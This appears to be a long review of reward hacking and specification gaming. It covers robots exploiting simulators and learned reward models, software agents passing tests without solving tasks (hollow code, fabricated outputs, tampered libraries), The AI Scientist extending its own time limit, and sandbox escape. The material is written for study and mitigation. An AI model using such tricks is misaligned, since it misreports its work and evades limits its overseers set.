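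The training data came from 10,000 recorded runs of an agent that moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame of the game into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted a small controller to survive as long as possible inside the second network's predictions, without access to the game.

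In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing at all in some runs. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the model sometimes predicts events that break the game's rules, particularly in situations unlike those in the recordings. The controller also received the model's internal state as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This meant it could learn which actions pushed that state towards a future without fireballs.

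Their main remedy was to make the model less predictable. The model gives probabilities for several possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the program chooses among them. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the actual game. The table shows average scores, with the spread after the ± sign. The last column is the model score minus the game score.

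| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | not applicable | 210 ± 108 | not applicable |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better in the game than random movement, but not all of this gap came from exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters failed to fire no matter what the agent did, because the model almost never sampled the less likely futures in which fireballs appear. Any controller would have scored well there, so controllers had nothing to learn from training.

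At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the game than in the model and solved the task. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, gives the same two scores. Randomness helped because a trick that depends on one exact prediction fails when the program often chooses another. But too much randomness makes the model too hard to learn from. Scores inside the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, while game scores peak at 1.15, so someone has to test controllers in the real environment to find the best setting.

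### A simulated robot that almost never fell

A learned model can also mislead by leaving out failures. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a published world model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The developers had released one data file, which contained 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground with no falls. Singh rebuilt their network, trained it on this file and then trained policies inside the trained network.

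In the rebuilt simulators, at most about one in 512 imagined episodes (0.2%) ended in a fall. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes that Singh ran "in physics", which here means a model of the robot that Singh built by hand in the physics engine MuJoCo. Nobody ran these policies on a real ANYmal, so the result shows a gap between a learned simulator and a conventional one.

The MuJoCo model is a reasonable but imperfect check. The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there, so the robot can walk in the model. But when Singh replayed recorded joint commands for two seconds, the model's predictions were worse than assuming that the robot's state had not changed.

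Three policies trained in rebuilt simulators had imagined scores of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, but always fell in MuJoCo. A policy trained in the developers' released model had an imagined score of only 2.07, but fell in just 10% of its MuJoCo episodes. The scores come from different simulators, so they aren't strictly comparable, but anyone choosing the policy with the highest imagined score would have picked one that always fell.

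Singh traced the failure to the data. The network that predicted the end of an episode had been trained without any examples of a fall. Even when Singh gave the simulators the true events leading up to a fall, they predicted it within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The failing policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy.

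Better predictions did not fix this. Singh generated 6 million steps of more varied data in MuJoCo and trained new simulators on them. One simulator predicted the robot's motion two seconds ahead more accurately than the released model did, but policies trained in the new simulators still didn't walk. One policy learned to end its imagined episodes after a single step. These simulators subtract a penalty from the score when their internal predictions disagree. This is a common way to keep policies close to the data and stop them from exploiting the dynamics, but here the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, which created a flaw in the score. Singh blames part of the failure on two mistakes in training the new simulators, so the experiment doesn't show that more data is useless.

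In a further test, Singh adjusted the released model slightly on MuJoCo data and evaluated 18 of the resulting copies. All 18 predicted both the next step and the next eight steps better than the original, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. Singh also ran the developers' policy, which was known to walk, inside each simulator and measured how well it followed its speed commands. In a secondary analysis, this measure ranked the simulators much better than eight-step accuracy did. However, it requires a policy that already works, which a team starting on a new robot would not have.

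### Noise and randomised simulators

Researchers recognised the danger long before learned world models. The 2021 review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* credits the roboticist Rodney Brooks with an early warning about overfitting to effects that occur only in simulation. Nick Jakobi and others, who introduced the term "reality gap" in the 1990s, added noise to a simulator so that evolved controllers could not rely on its exact details.

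Noise works best against exploits that need precision. Sims's jumpers had to bring two corners together in a particular way, and noisy joints would often have made them miss. Cheney's soft robots gained energy whenever a cell sank into the ground, so a little noise would probably not have stopped them. Noise that changes at every step also tends to average out over a run, while a wrong mass or a missing force affects every step in the same direction.

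Domain randomisation deals with wrong masses more directly. The engineer draws new values for mass, friction, delay and other parameters from chosen ranges, and trains one policy to do well across all of them. A behaviour that raises the reward at only one value of friction gains little on average. Muratore and colleagues trained policies this way for two balancing machines, and the policies transferred to the hardware in most cases.

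The 100 equally good policies show what averaging can and cannot do. Suppose part of each policy's error is the same in every version of the simulator, with standard deviation σ_shared, and the rest varies independently between versions, with standard deviation σ_varied. After averaging over n versions, the winner's expected overestimate is

$$
2.51\,\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{varied}}^2}{n}}
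$$

Using more versions of the simulator reduces the second term towards zero but does not change the first. Randomising friction does not fix a collision routine or add a missing damper to a simulated drawer. Muratore and colleagues also developed a rule for stopping training, which compares a policy with others trained on fresh sets of simulators and estimates how much it would lose in a new simulator. This estimate has the same limit because it applies only to simulators drawn from the same distribution.

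A policy trained with very wide randomisation ranges may move too cautiously because it must cope with almost any friction. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, say that robotics teams have largely given up heavy randomisation for this reason and measure their robots more carefully instead. Their position paper draws on work with one large humanoid robot, however, and Wong and colleagues still list randomisation among the common methods.

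### Hardware checks and second simulators

Testing on the real robot catches errors that every version of a simulator shares, but real trials are slow and the first can be dangerous. Collins and colleagues describe a method by Koos and others that gets more information from a few trials. It tests some evolved controllers on the robot, uses the results to predict which others will transfer, and selects for predicted transfer as well as score. Collins and colleagues object that this restricts the search to behaviour the simulator gets right. The method would reject useful movements that the simulator models badly, along with the exploits.

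Running controllers in a second simulator can filter out some physics exploits. Eaton and others evolved behaviour for a small humanoid robot, the Nao, in one simulator, then ran the successful controllers in a different one and removed those that exploited unrealistic situations. The remaining controllers performed better on the real robot, after a person had corrected an instability. The method still misses exploits that depend on something both simulators leave out.

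Morgenstein and colleagues deliberately start with an inaccurate simulator. Their first model of the humanoid robot Apollo has no joint friction, no delays and no limits on torque, which makes walking easier to learn. They then train a second policy, in a simulator checked against the hardware, to reproduce the first policy's body movements with its own motor commands. If a movement depended on unlimited torque, the second policy would have to find an achievable version or fail to reproduce it. They report running the second policy on the real Apollo without further training, but give no success rate. The approach depends on an accurate second simulator, which took extensive measurement to build.

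### Training a simulator against its exploiters

A simulator can be accurate on average and still be wrong in the few places that a policy will exploit. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore train it against the policy that it misjudges most. If V_π(M) is the value of policy π in the true environment M, and V_π(M̂) is its value in the simulator M̂, the aim is

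$$
\min_{\hat{M}} \; \max_{\pi} \; \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M}) \right|
$$

The quantity inside the bars is the size of the dynamics gap. The inner maximum selects the policy with the largest gap, and the outer minimum selects the simulator that makes this largest gap as small as possible.

Trying every policy is impossible, but Dann and colleagues prove that finding the policy on which the simulator is most wrong is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is the simulator's error at each step. Their algorithm trains a policy to go where the simulator's predictions are poor, collects real data there, retrains the simulator and repeats. In one demonstration, an agent had to pass through a gap in a wall, where a strong wind blew. Random data rarely included the gap, so the first simulator predicted the wind's effect poorly, and the algorithm then concentrated its sampling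 at the gap.

They next tested prediction on five control tasks, starting from data that contained too few difficult events, such as ground contact and joints hitting their limits. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, their method reduced error on these events by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. Average error overall also fell in four tasks, but on Pendulum it rose from 0.055 to 0.076 because the simulator became less accurate elsewhere.

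More importantly, policies trained only in the learned simulators worked outside them, with nearly optimal results in all four tasks tried. A baseline that gathered its data by pursuing reward in the usual way produced useless policies in three of the four. Neither method penalised policies for straying from the data, so the comparison doesn't show whether minimax training is better than such penalties.

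The "real" environment in these experiments was again a MuJoCo simulation, in which each method took a million steps to gather data. At ANYmal's rate of 50 steps a second, that would be about five and a half hours of movement. Much of it would be in the situations the simulator predicts worst, where a physical robot may well fall. The theoretical guarantees also require the data to cover the situations that the policies of interest will reach. If collecting data on falls is too dangerous, the simulator may remain wrong about them.

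## Do measurement exploits carry over to real robots and software agents?

A measurement exploit doesn't depend on faulty physics, so it seems likely to carry over to the real world. "Carry over" can mean three things. The same trick may earn a high score in the real world, or the real-world measurement may only have the same type of flaw and require a different trick to exploit it. A policy may also keep behaving the same way after training, when nobody is scoring it any more.

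A particular exploit can fail on a real robot even if the measurement of success is still exploitable. Flipping the Lego brick scored well because a program read the height of one point on it from the simulator. If a real arm's designers judge grasps from camera images instead, an upside-down brick on a table probably won't look like a brick in a gripper, so flipping it would earn no reward. But a hovering hand could still appear to be grasping the brick in images from a single camera.

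Engineers usually freeze a policy when training ends and stop computing rewards. The reward was never one of the policy's inputs, so a frozen policy that learned to flip bricks keeps flipping them without it.

### Success classifiers as rewards

Few real robots have a program that knows where every object is. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe a common alternative, a success classifier. This is a neural network that learns from example images to estimate the probability that a new image shows a finished task. The robot's reward in state s is the logarithm of that probability:

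$$
r(s) = \log p(\text{success} \mid s)
$$

The reward is zero when the classifier is certain of success and falls as success looks less likely. It often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, which helps the policy learn.

A classifier is reliable only for images like the ones it learned from. A robot in training visits tens of thousands of states, and many resemble none of the examples. The arm may block the camera's view, for instance, or a mug may end up on its side. The classifier still scores these images, and some of the scores will be too high. The learning algorithm then trains the policy to return to the states with those scores. According to Singh and colleagues, only a set of failure examples that covers every possible state would prevent this.

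A 2018 method called VICE (variational inverse control with events) takes the missing failures from the policy's own experience. It keeps adding the states that the policy visits to the classifier's examples of failure, and keeps retraining the classifier. To see why this works, suppose the classifier learns from equal numbers of successes and failures, and a particular state makes up a share q of the successes and a share p of the failures. The best possible estimate for that state is then

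$$
p(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{q}{q + p}
$$

A state that fools the classifier does not appear among the user's pictures of success, so q is zero, and the estimate falls to zero once the policy has visited the state often enough. As the policy improves, real successes also end up among the failures, but they appear in the user's pictures too. If they are equally common in both sets, the estimate is one half, so a real success still earns more reward than a state that only fools the classifier.

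VICE needed around 50,000 example images and millions of steps of experience, which is impractical on a real robot. Singh and colleagues adapted it to reuse stored experience. At regular intervals, their program also picks the recent state with the highest estimated probability of success and asks the user whether it is a success. They chose high-scoring states because a policy can exploit only the states that the classifier wrongly rates as successes.

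This was tested on a real robot arm that learned from camera images. Training used 80 pictures of success for each task, 25 to 75 questions, and 90 minutes to four hours of practice. The table shows success rates over 10 trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE only | Questions only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
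| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The zeros for the fixed classifier are consistent with exploitation but don't prove it, because Singh and colleagues don't describe what the failing robots did. In a simulated door-opening task, they also tried a correct reward given only for success, and nearly every run failed. A policy can therefore fail without exploiting anything, because it succeeds too rarely to learn.

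Neither VICE nor questions would help if a false success looked exactly like a real one, as with the hovering hand.

### Real robots that learned as intended

Some real robots have trained on learned rewards with no sign of exploitation. In *SERL* (2024), Luo, Hu and colleagues used success classifiers to train one policy to route a cable into a clip and another to move an object between bins. Both policies had a perfect success rate over 100 trials, and the cable policy took 31 minutes to train. In *PAKT* (2026), Johannsmeier and Narang trained an arm on four assembly tasks, including pushing a memory module into its slot. Each task had its own classifier, which the researchers froze before training the policy. The policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of their final runs.

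Each *PAKT* classifier learned from about 3,000 images of failure and 1,500 of success. The failure images deliberately included near misses, such as half-inserted parts and a memory module touching the wrong slot. Johannsmeier and Narang say these examples reduced false positives and made the reward considerably more reliable.

Other features of the set-up probably helped. Each attempt began with the part already in the gripper and the arm near a fixed position, so the robot had less opportunity to reach strange states. Half of each batch of training data came from human demonstrations and corrections, which made the intended outcome easy to find. An operator also took over whenever the robot lost alignment or behaved poorly, and would presumably have interrupted it if it had settled on a false success.

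Johannsmeier and Narang don't say whether a person or the classifier judged the final runs. If the classifier did, a false success would have counted as a real one. But the operator watched the training and would probably have noticed if false successes were common.

### The wrong drawer

Building a classifier for every task takes time, so researchers have begun to train general reward models, which score a video of a robot against a written instruction. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when a policy trains on such a model's scores. Its main example, Robometer, takes eight frames of video and an instruction, and estimates the probability that the robot has succeeded by the last frame.

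The robot was instructed to "open the middle drawer" of a simulated cabinet. To succeed, it had to leave that drawer at least 54 millimetres open. The upper drawer was already partly open, and the researchers counted a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled it more than 20 millimetres further and did not complete the task. They took these measurements from the simulator's exact positions, which Robometer never received.

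The policy had first learned from demonstrations, without any reward. The researchers did five training runs from this starting point with Robometer's score as the reward. As a control, they did five more with the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each run had 5,040 practice attempts, followed by 512 test attempts.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
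|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| After training on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 47.6% |
| After training on true completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 53.2% |

Training on the reward model Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Both rose in all five runs. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points, while its 1.6-point rise in wrong-object failures was within the margin of error. The task, starting policy and learning algorithm were the same, so the difference must come from the reward. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, also raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6.

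Luo and colleagues then ran the frozen policies on a real robot arm, in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one. None of the policies had been trained on the real robot. They ran 120 trials of the starting policy and 120 trials for each reward, 40 for each of its three training runs.

| Policy | Successes in 120 trials | Wrong drawer in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13 | 10 |
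| After training on Robometer | 21 | 29 |
| After training on true completion | 24 | 12 |

The policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on true completion. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 percentage points. The evidence that Robometer training improved success on the real robot is weaker, since the increase from 13 to 21 successes could be due to chance.

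No reward model guided the robot during these trials, so the policies kept the habit without the reward. To test whether the trick would also score highly in reality, the researchers gave Robometer the videos of the starting policy's 120 real trials. It gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials. These averages rest on only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes, but they suggest that Robometer makes the same mistake with real images. If so, a robot trained on it in the real world would be rewarded for opening the wrong drawer, although the researchers did not try this.

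### Why a rising success rate can hide the failure

A team that trained this policy would probably check whether the reward model separates successes from failures and whether success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

If someone picks one success and one failure at random from the starting policy's simulated attempts, Robometer gives the success a higher score 85% of the time. But most of those failures accomplished little, and Robometer easily tells them from successes. When the failure is a wrong-object failure, the figure is only 54%, barely better than a coin toss. There were 72 wrong-object failures among the 424 failures, so the overall figure is a weighted average:

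$$
0.850 \approx \frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914
$$

The easy comparisons outnumber the hard ones by almost five to one, so they hide how badly Robometer does on the latter.

Success rose for a similar reason. The starting policy's successes scored 0.64 on average and its wrong-object failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all its attempts. Because both scored far above average, training made both more common.

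Luo and colleagues describe this with an idealised model of training, in which the policy seeks a high score but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. Let p₀(c) be the share of attempts that end in outcome c before training, r the score of an attempt, and β the strength of the penalty. After training, the share is

$$
p_\beta(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\,\mathbb{E}_0\!\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\right]}{\sum_{c'} p_0(c')\,\mathbb{E}_0\!\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid c'\right]}
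$$

where 𝔼₀ is an average over the starting policy's attempts. The exponential gives more weight to high-scoring attempts, and the denominator makes the shares add up to one. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average.

A rough calculation with the formula comes close to the measured results. It assumes that every attempt with a given outcome receives that outcome's average score, which is about 0.18 for the other failures. With 1/β set to 2, which reproduces the measured fall in other failures, the formula predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong-object failures, compared with the measured 27% and 25%. Real training is more complicated, partly because it also creates new behaviour.

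A success rate also treats all failures alike, although opening the wrong drawer may be worse than opening none. Suppose one wrong-object failure does k times as much harm as a success does good. For every 100 attempts, training on Robometer then changes the policy's worth by

$$
10.2 - 10.9k
$$

successes' worth, compared with 13.9 − 1.6k for training on true completion. If k is 1, training on Robometer leaves the robot slightly worse off than before, while training on true completion gains about 12. The wrong drawer may be only a nuisance if the robot fetches tools, but k could easily exceed 1 if it fetches medicine.

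Moderate training produced a success rate that seemed to justify continuing, but stronger optimisation can make the failure obvious. In another experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers, which determined how it moved. In one run trained on Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 in 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same kind of training on true completion reached 54 successes.

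### Checks and repairs

Luo and colleagues propose checking the reward model before training, because the starting policy's attempts are enough to predict which outcomes training will favour. Engineers run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score the attempts with the reward model. In the drawer task, the reward fails the check if wrong-object failures score above the overall average. The check took at most 512 attempts in their studies, about a tenth of the number in one training run.

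They also tested the idea on a second task, stacking a bright red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly took the place of stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores of those two outcomes, rather than between either score and the average of all attempts. The researchers predicted that Robometer would score stacking the decoy higher in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69%, while in the other two it fell from 18% to zero.

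The check gave the right answer in all nine of their main studies, and in seven of them the prediction came before training. But it requires someone to think of the relevant failure in advance. Peter Krcah would have had to list "kicks its foot into the air while falling head first" as an outcome before his creatures evolved to do it. The check also cannot flag behaviour that the starting policy never shows.

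Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by removing the misleading evidence from the video that Robometer scored. After each attempt, their program copied the simulated scene, returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting state, and rendered new frames for Robometer to score. A robot that had opened only the upper drawer now appeared to have opened nothing. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

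Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, similar to the changes from training on true completion. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 13 of 120 trials, compared with 29 for the original Robometer policies. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved, failed in the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

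This repair requires a simulator during training, because a real drawer can't be moved back in video that has already been recorded. For training on a real robot, better examples may be more practical. Luo and colleagues recommend that developers of reward models include failures in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. The *PAKT* team did something similar for one task by recording the memory module touching the wrong slot.

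Another approach leaves the reward alone and filters the experiences the agent learns from. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a program that checks any new experience whose reward differs noticeably from the agent's learned prediction. The program trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without, and estimates how well each would do by the agent's current standards. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower that estimate.

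In four simple grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, agents using the method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Some of the flaws imitated faulty sensors. For example, a four-legged walker received a false bonus for hitting the ground hard while moving fast, as if its motion sensor had overloaded. Opryshko and colleagues did not report tests on a real robot.

The method also needs initial data that contain no exploits, so that the agent starts with the right standards. For this reason, the method would probably not have prevented the wrong-drawer failures. About one in seven of the starting policy's attempts already opened the wrong drawer, and Robometer scored them almost as highly as successes. An agent that started with those data would learn to expect a high reward for the wrong drawer, so the program would have nothing unusual to examine.

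### Tests and graders for software agents

Software agents are language models that carry out tasks on a computer, such as writing a program or configuring a server. Their reward usually comes from automated tests or from another model that grades the result. Wang and colleagues point out that checking a final answer does not assess how the model reached it. A sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning can therefore earn the same reward.

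An exploit that passes a set of tests will pass them again wherever they run. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset by Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, contains tasks whose tests an agent can pass without doing the work. It includes close equivalents of GenProg's empty list.

The researchers started with 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks. For each task, they instructed the agent to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. More than 40,000 attempts produced 395 suspect tasks, and a second round confirmed 331 of them, about 18% of the original set. The second round included three leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

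That round produced 3,632 successful exploits, which the researchers sorted into overlapping categories. They labelled 2,243 as hollow implementations, programs that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 1,071 cases, the agent fabricated the expected output. In 428 cases, it replaced or altered system programs or standard libraries that the tests relied on.

These numbers show that this type of flaw is common in tests that researchers use to measure ability. They do not show how often agents cheat unprompted, because the prompts asked for exploits. The models also responded differently to that instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 still solved the task legitimately in 1,027 of its 2,462 attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 38 of 2,163.

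The most direct fix is to improve the tests, but Bercovich and colleagues note that the exploits are specific to individual tasks, so one general patch will not remove them. They also had GPT-5.4 read records of the attempts and rate how suspicious each one looked. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate attempts, it caught 82% of the exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 44% when it saw only the agent's commands and their results.

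## Are simulator-bug exploits still evidence about agents in the real world?

On one view, the twitching swimmers and flying jumpers were useful bug reports, but they show only that some simulators were poor. A physics exploit needs simulated dynamics that differ from the real ones, so by definition a robot that trains and works in the real world will never find one. Every classical physics exploit also depended on a fault in a particular piece of software, and most disappeared once somebody repaired it. Real physics has had much harder testing, including centuries of failed attempts to build a machine that produces free energy.

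Krakovna and colleagues raise this objection to answer it, without attributing it to anyone. It seems to have no well-known defender in this strong form. A partial version appears in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, a blog post whose author helped train a simulated cheetah that is on Krakovna's list of exploits. The post treats the difference between simulators and reality as a good thing because it "prevents some of the most exploitative behaviors". It adds that feedback between an agent and the physical world is slower, because moving bodies respond far more slowly than computers. But it limits this reassurance to the physical world. An agent that handles email or bank accounts works in software, where it can train on the real systems.

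Lehman and colleagues argue that a population of programs that copy themselves, vary and compete is a real instance of evolution. They are answering a related complaint, that digital evolution can't teach biologists anything because "it is only a simulation". Similarly, the water in Sims's experiment was simulated, but a program really did generate variants of the swimmers and keep the fast ones. The swimmers could therefore be good evidence about what such a search does, though not about real water.

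### The failure-of-abstraction reply

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the bug is only a symptom of an underlying failure of abstraction. An abstraction is a simplified description that omits whatever seems safe to ignore. Code Bullet could think of his walking robot as a body with solid legs, but the learning algorithm worked with a program in which the legs could overlap.

Krakovna and colleagues give the hypothetical real-world example of a system for optimising traffic. Its designers might assume, probably without ever considering the question, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security vulnerabilities, and a sufficiently clever agent might discover that it does. Krakovna and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more likely as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail. If each assumption independently has a 99% chance of being true, a task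 that depends on 10 of them has a 90% chance of being free of error, and a task that depends on 200 has a 13% chance.

The analogy is weaker than it first appears. Code Bullet was right that legs are solid in the real world but wrong about his simulator, while the traffic designers would be wrong about the real world. A bug in real routing software would survive a replay test, so an agent that used it would be more like the program that won at five-in-a-row by crashing its opponents than like the sliding robot. In both Code Bullet's case and the traffic case, though, a search finds the places where a designer's description is wrong.

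There is good evidence for that general claim. Evolution and reinforcement learning have both found such places, in simulators that different people wrote decades apart, and often the designers learned of the fault only from the result. It doesn't follow that real systems contain flaws that are as easy to reach or as rewarding. To see what is missing, suppose a task depends on n assumptions, of which a share f is false. Let r be the share of false assumptions that the agent can reach, and g the share of those that pay better than the intended behaviour. The expected number of usable exploits is then

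$$
n \times f \times r \times g
$$

Suppose a designer makes 200 assumptions and 1% of them, or two, are false. If an agent can reach half of the false assumptions (r) and benefits from exploiting half of those (g), the expected number of usable exploits is 0.5. If the agent can reach only one in 20, the number falls to 0.05, although the designer has made just as many mistakes. The simulator cases are therefore evidence that designers make mistakes without noticing, but much weaker evidence about r and g outside simulators.

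Whether an agent can reach a bug depends partly on what the agent can do. A traffic agent that sends messages to routing software has many more ways to trigger a bug in it than one that only changes the timing of lights. It also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 triggers a certain flaw. A simulator that runs a million attempts will almost certainly reveal it. A real robot that makes one attempt a minute would need nearly two years to make that many. After about three and a half days, or 5,000 attempts, it would have only a 5% chance of having found the flaw. This supports the point in Interconnects about slow physical feedback, at least for robots that learn on the job.

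A better search can find flaws that weaker ones miss. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Martin Klissarov and others, whose agents had to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down in NetHack. The researchers had used a language model to build a reward for apparent progress. Their agents succeeded 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate, but without leaving the first level. They killed and ate a yellow mold, which made them hallucinate, so that monsters kept changing their appearance until one looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success counted this as reaching the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had never found the trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored the game more deeply.

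How much an agent gains by exploiting a flaw depends on what else it could do. Some simulator errors bring extremely large rewards because nothing in the program limits the energy a body can gain, whereas a real machine needs a source of energy. In software, even an easy exploit may earn less than playing normally. OpenAI trained agents to play Minecraft and rewarded them for obtaining items. Some learned to make an item appear without crafting it by clicking on it in the recipe book and immediately closing the inventory. They received the reward, but the item was useless, so they couldn't make the tools that lead to larger rewards. A version of the agent first trained on recordings of people's opening minutes of play did not develop the habit. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent can reliably craft real tools, it will abandon the shortcut because using it lowers the total reward.

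### Surprises under real physics

The strongest evidence for the reply comes from hardware. Thompson's circuit and the evolved radio both used physical effects that their designers had not planned for, and no simulator was involved. Bird and Layzell, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, concluded that evolution on hardware "will potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behavior". Even if real physics has no bugs, evolution could exploit these effects because the engineers' understanding of the circuit was incomplete.

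Both circuits depended on their surroundings, however, so a company that copied either design would probably have discovered this dependence as soon as it tried a second chip or a different room. That check is missing when a machine learns and works in the same place, so a factory robot that trains at one bench and stays there could use a quirk of that bench for years.

Circuits are also unusually quick to test. The radio's fitness function needed only a 2-millisecond sample of each candidate's output, whereas a robot arm needs seconds or minutes to finish an attempt. A search can therefore test many more circuits than arm movements in the same time, so the hardware cases don't show that a search using a robot arm would find equally obscure effects.

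A search on hardware can also discover unexpected behaviour that works on more than one machine. Lehman and colleagues describe small two-wheeled robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to drive towards a light. The textbook method is to steer gently left and right, but many of the robots spun their way there. Spinning worked better despite differences between individual robots, and it got them stuck in corners less often. It was also easier for evolution to find, because a wide range of settings produces it, while steering requires a delicate balance. Spinning was a legitimate solution, since the robots did reach the light.

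An exploit can carry over in the same way if it uses a feature that many machines share. In one entry on Krakovna's public list, the owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded it for speed and discouraged it from hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers at the back. The story is the owner's brief account, but the flaw it describes is in the design rather than in one machine. This is a measurement exploit that relied on the false assumption that the sensors would register every collision.

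### What a sandbox keeps out of reach

Simulation can also hide problems that would appear in the real world. Krakovna and colleagues write that designers commonly assume an agent's actions cannot affect the specification of its task. They consider this assumption true in a sandboxed simulator, which is closed off from the outside. In the real world, they argue, every specification has a physical form, such as a reward function stored on a computer or preferences in a person's head, and an agent could change it.

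A simulated walker, for instance, only chooses a torque for each joint. Separate code computes the reward, and no sequence of torques can alter that code unless the simulator has a serious security flaw. A real robot's reward may pass through a camera, a cable and a computer in the same room as the robot. Krakovna and colleagues extend their traffic example to human preferences. A navigation system can satisfy its users by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both earn a high reward, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear distinction between them for such a system.

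The classical cases may therefore understate measurement exploits. If an agent has no way to tamper with its reward, 10,000 runs without tampering are no evidence that it would leave the reward alone if given access. This applies mainly to tampering, because badly chosen proxies and misleading camera angles can also occur inside a simulator, and the classical record contains many of them.

Some agents and candidate programs with access to the measurement of their success have tampered with it. One of GenProg's candidates, for example, deleted the correct answers. Dharna and colleagues report a similar case from FunSearch, which evolves programs to solve mathematical problems. The researchers checked each program's output against a stored correct answer, and FunSearch found this answer in memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

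Dharna and colleagues also describe The AI Scientist, a system built on language models that writes and runs its own experiments. Its developers limited each run to two hours. When one experiment exceeded the limit, the system edited the code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it added a command that made the script restart itself repeatedly until it crashed. These edits changed a restriction on the work rather than a reward, but the restriction was also vulnerable because the system could edit the file that contained it.

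Even if an agent can tamper with the measurement of its success, training may not favour tampering. GenProg's deletion helped every other candidate equally, so selection did not favour the candidate responsible afterwards. The deletion also took only one simple action.

Altering most reward channels would take more than one action. Suppose tampering requires a particular sequence of 10 actions, with 10 options at each step, and earns nothing until the sequence is complete. Random trial and error would get it right once in 10 billion attempts on average. An agent that understands computers could work out the sequence without trying it first. Krakovna and colleagues' most extreme example, in which a system hijacks its own computer and sets its reward to a high value, accordingly involves "a very advanced AI system".

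A sandbox is also only as secure as the software that enforces it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes that researchers generally took no precautions against escape because they didn't believe the AI of the time could get out of its test simulations. But it also points out that in 2014 someone used a memory flaw in Super Mario World to jump to the end screen a few minutes into play. Virtual machines, which researchers often use as an extra layer of security, have exploitable flaws too. Containment in the classical cases therefore depended partly on the software and partly on the agents' inability to find a way out. A more capable agent in the same sandbox might find other exploits.

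### Anecdotes and rates

One well-documented case, the evolved radio, is enough to show that a search can exploit a designer's false assumptions outside a simulator. The published cases are a poor sample for estimating how often this happens.

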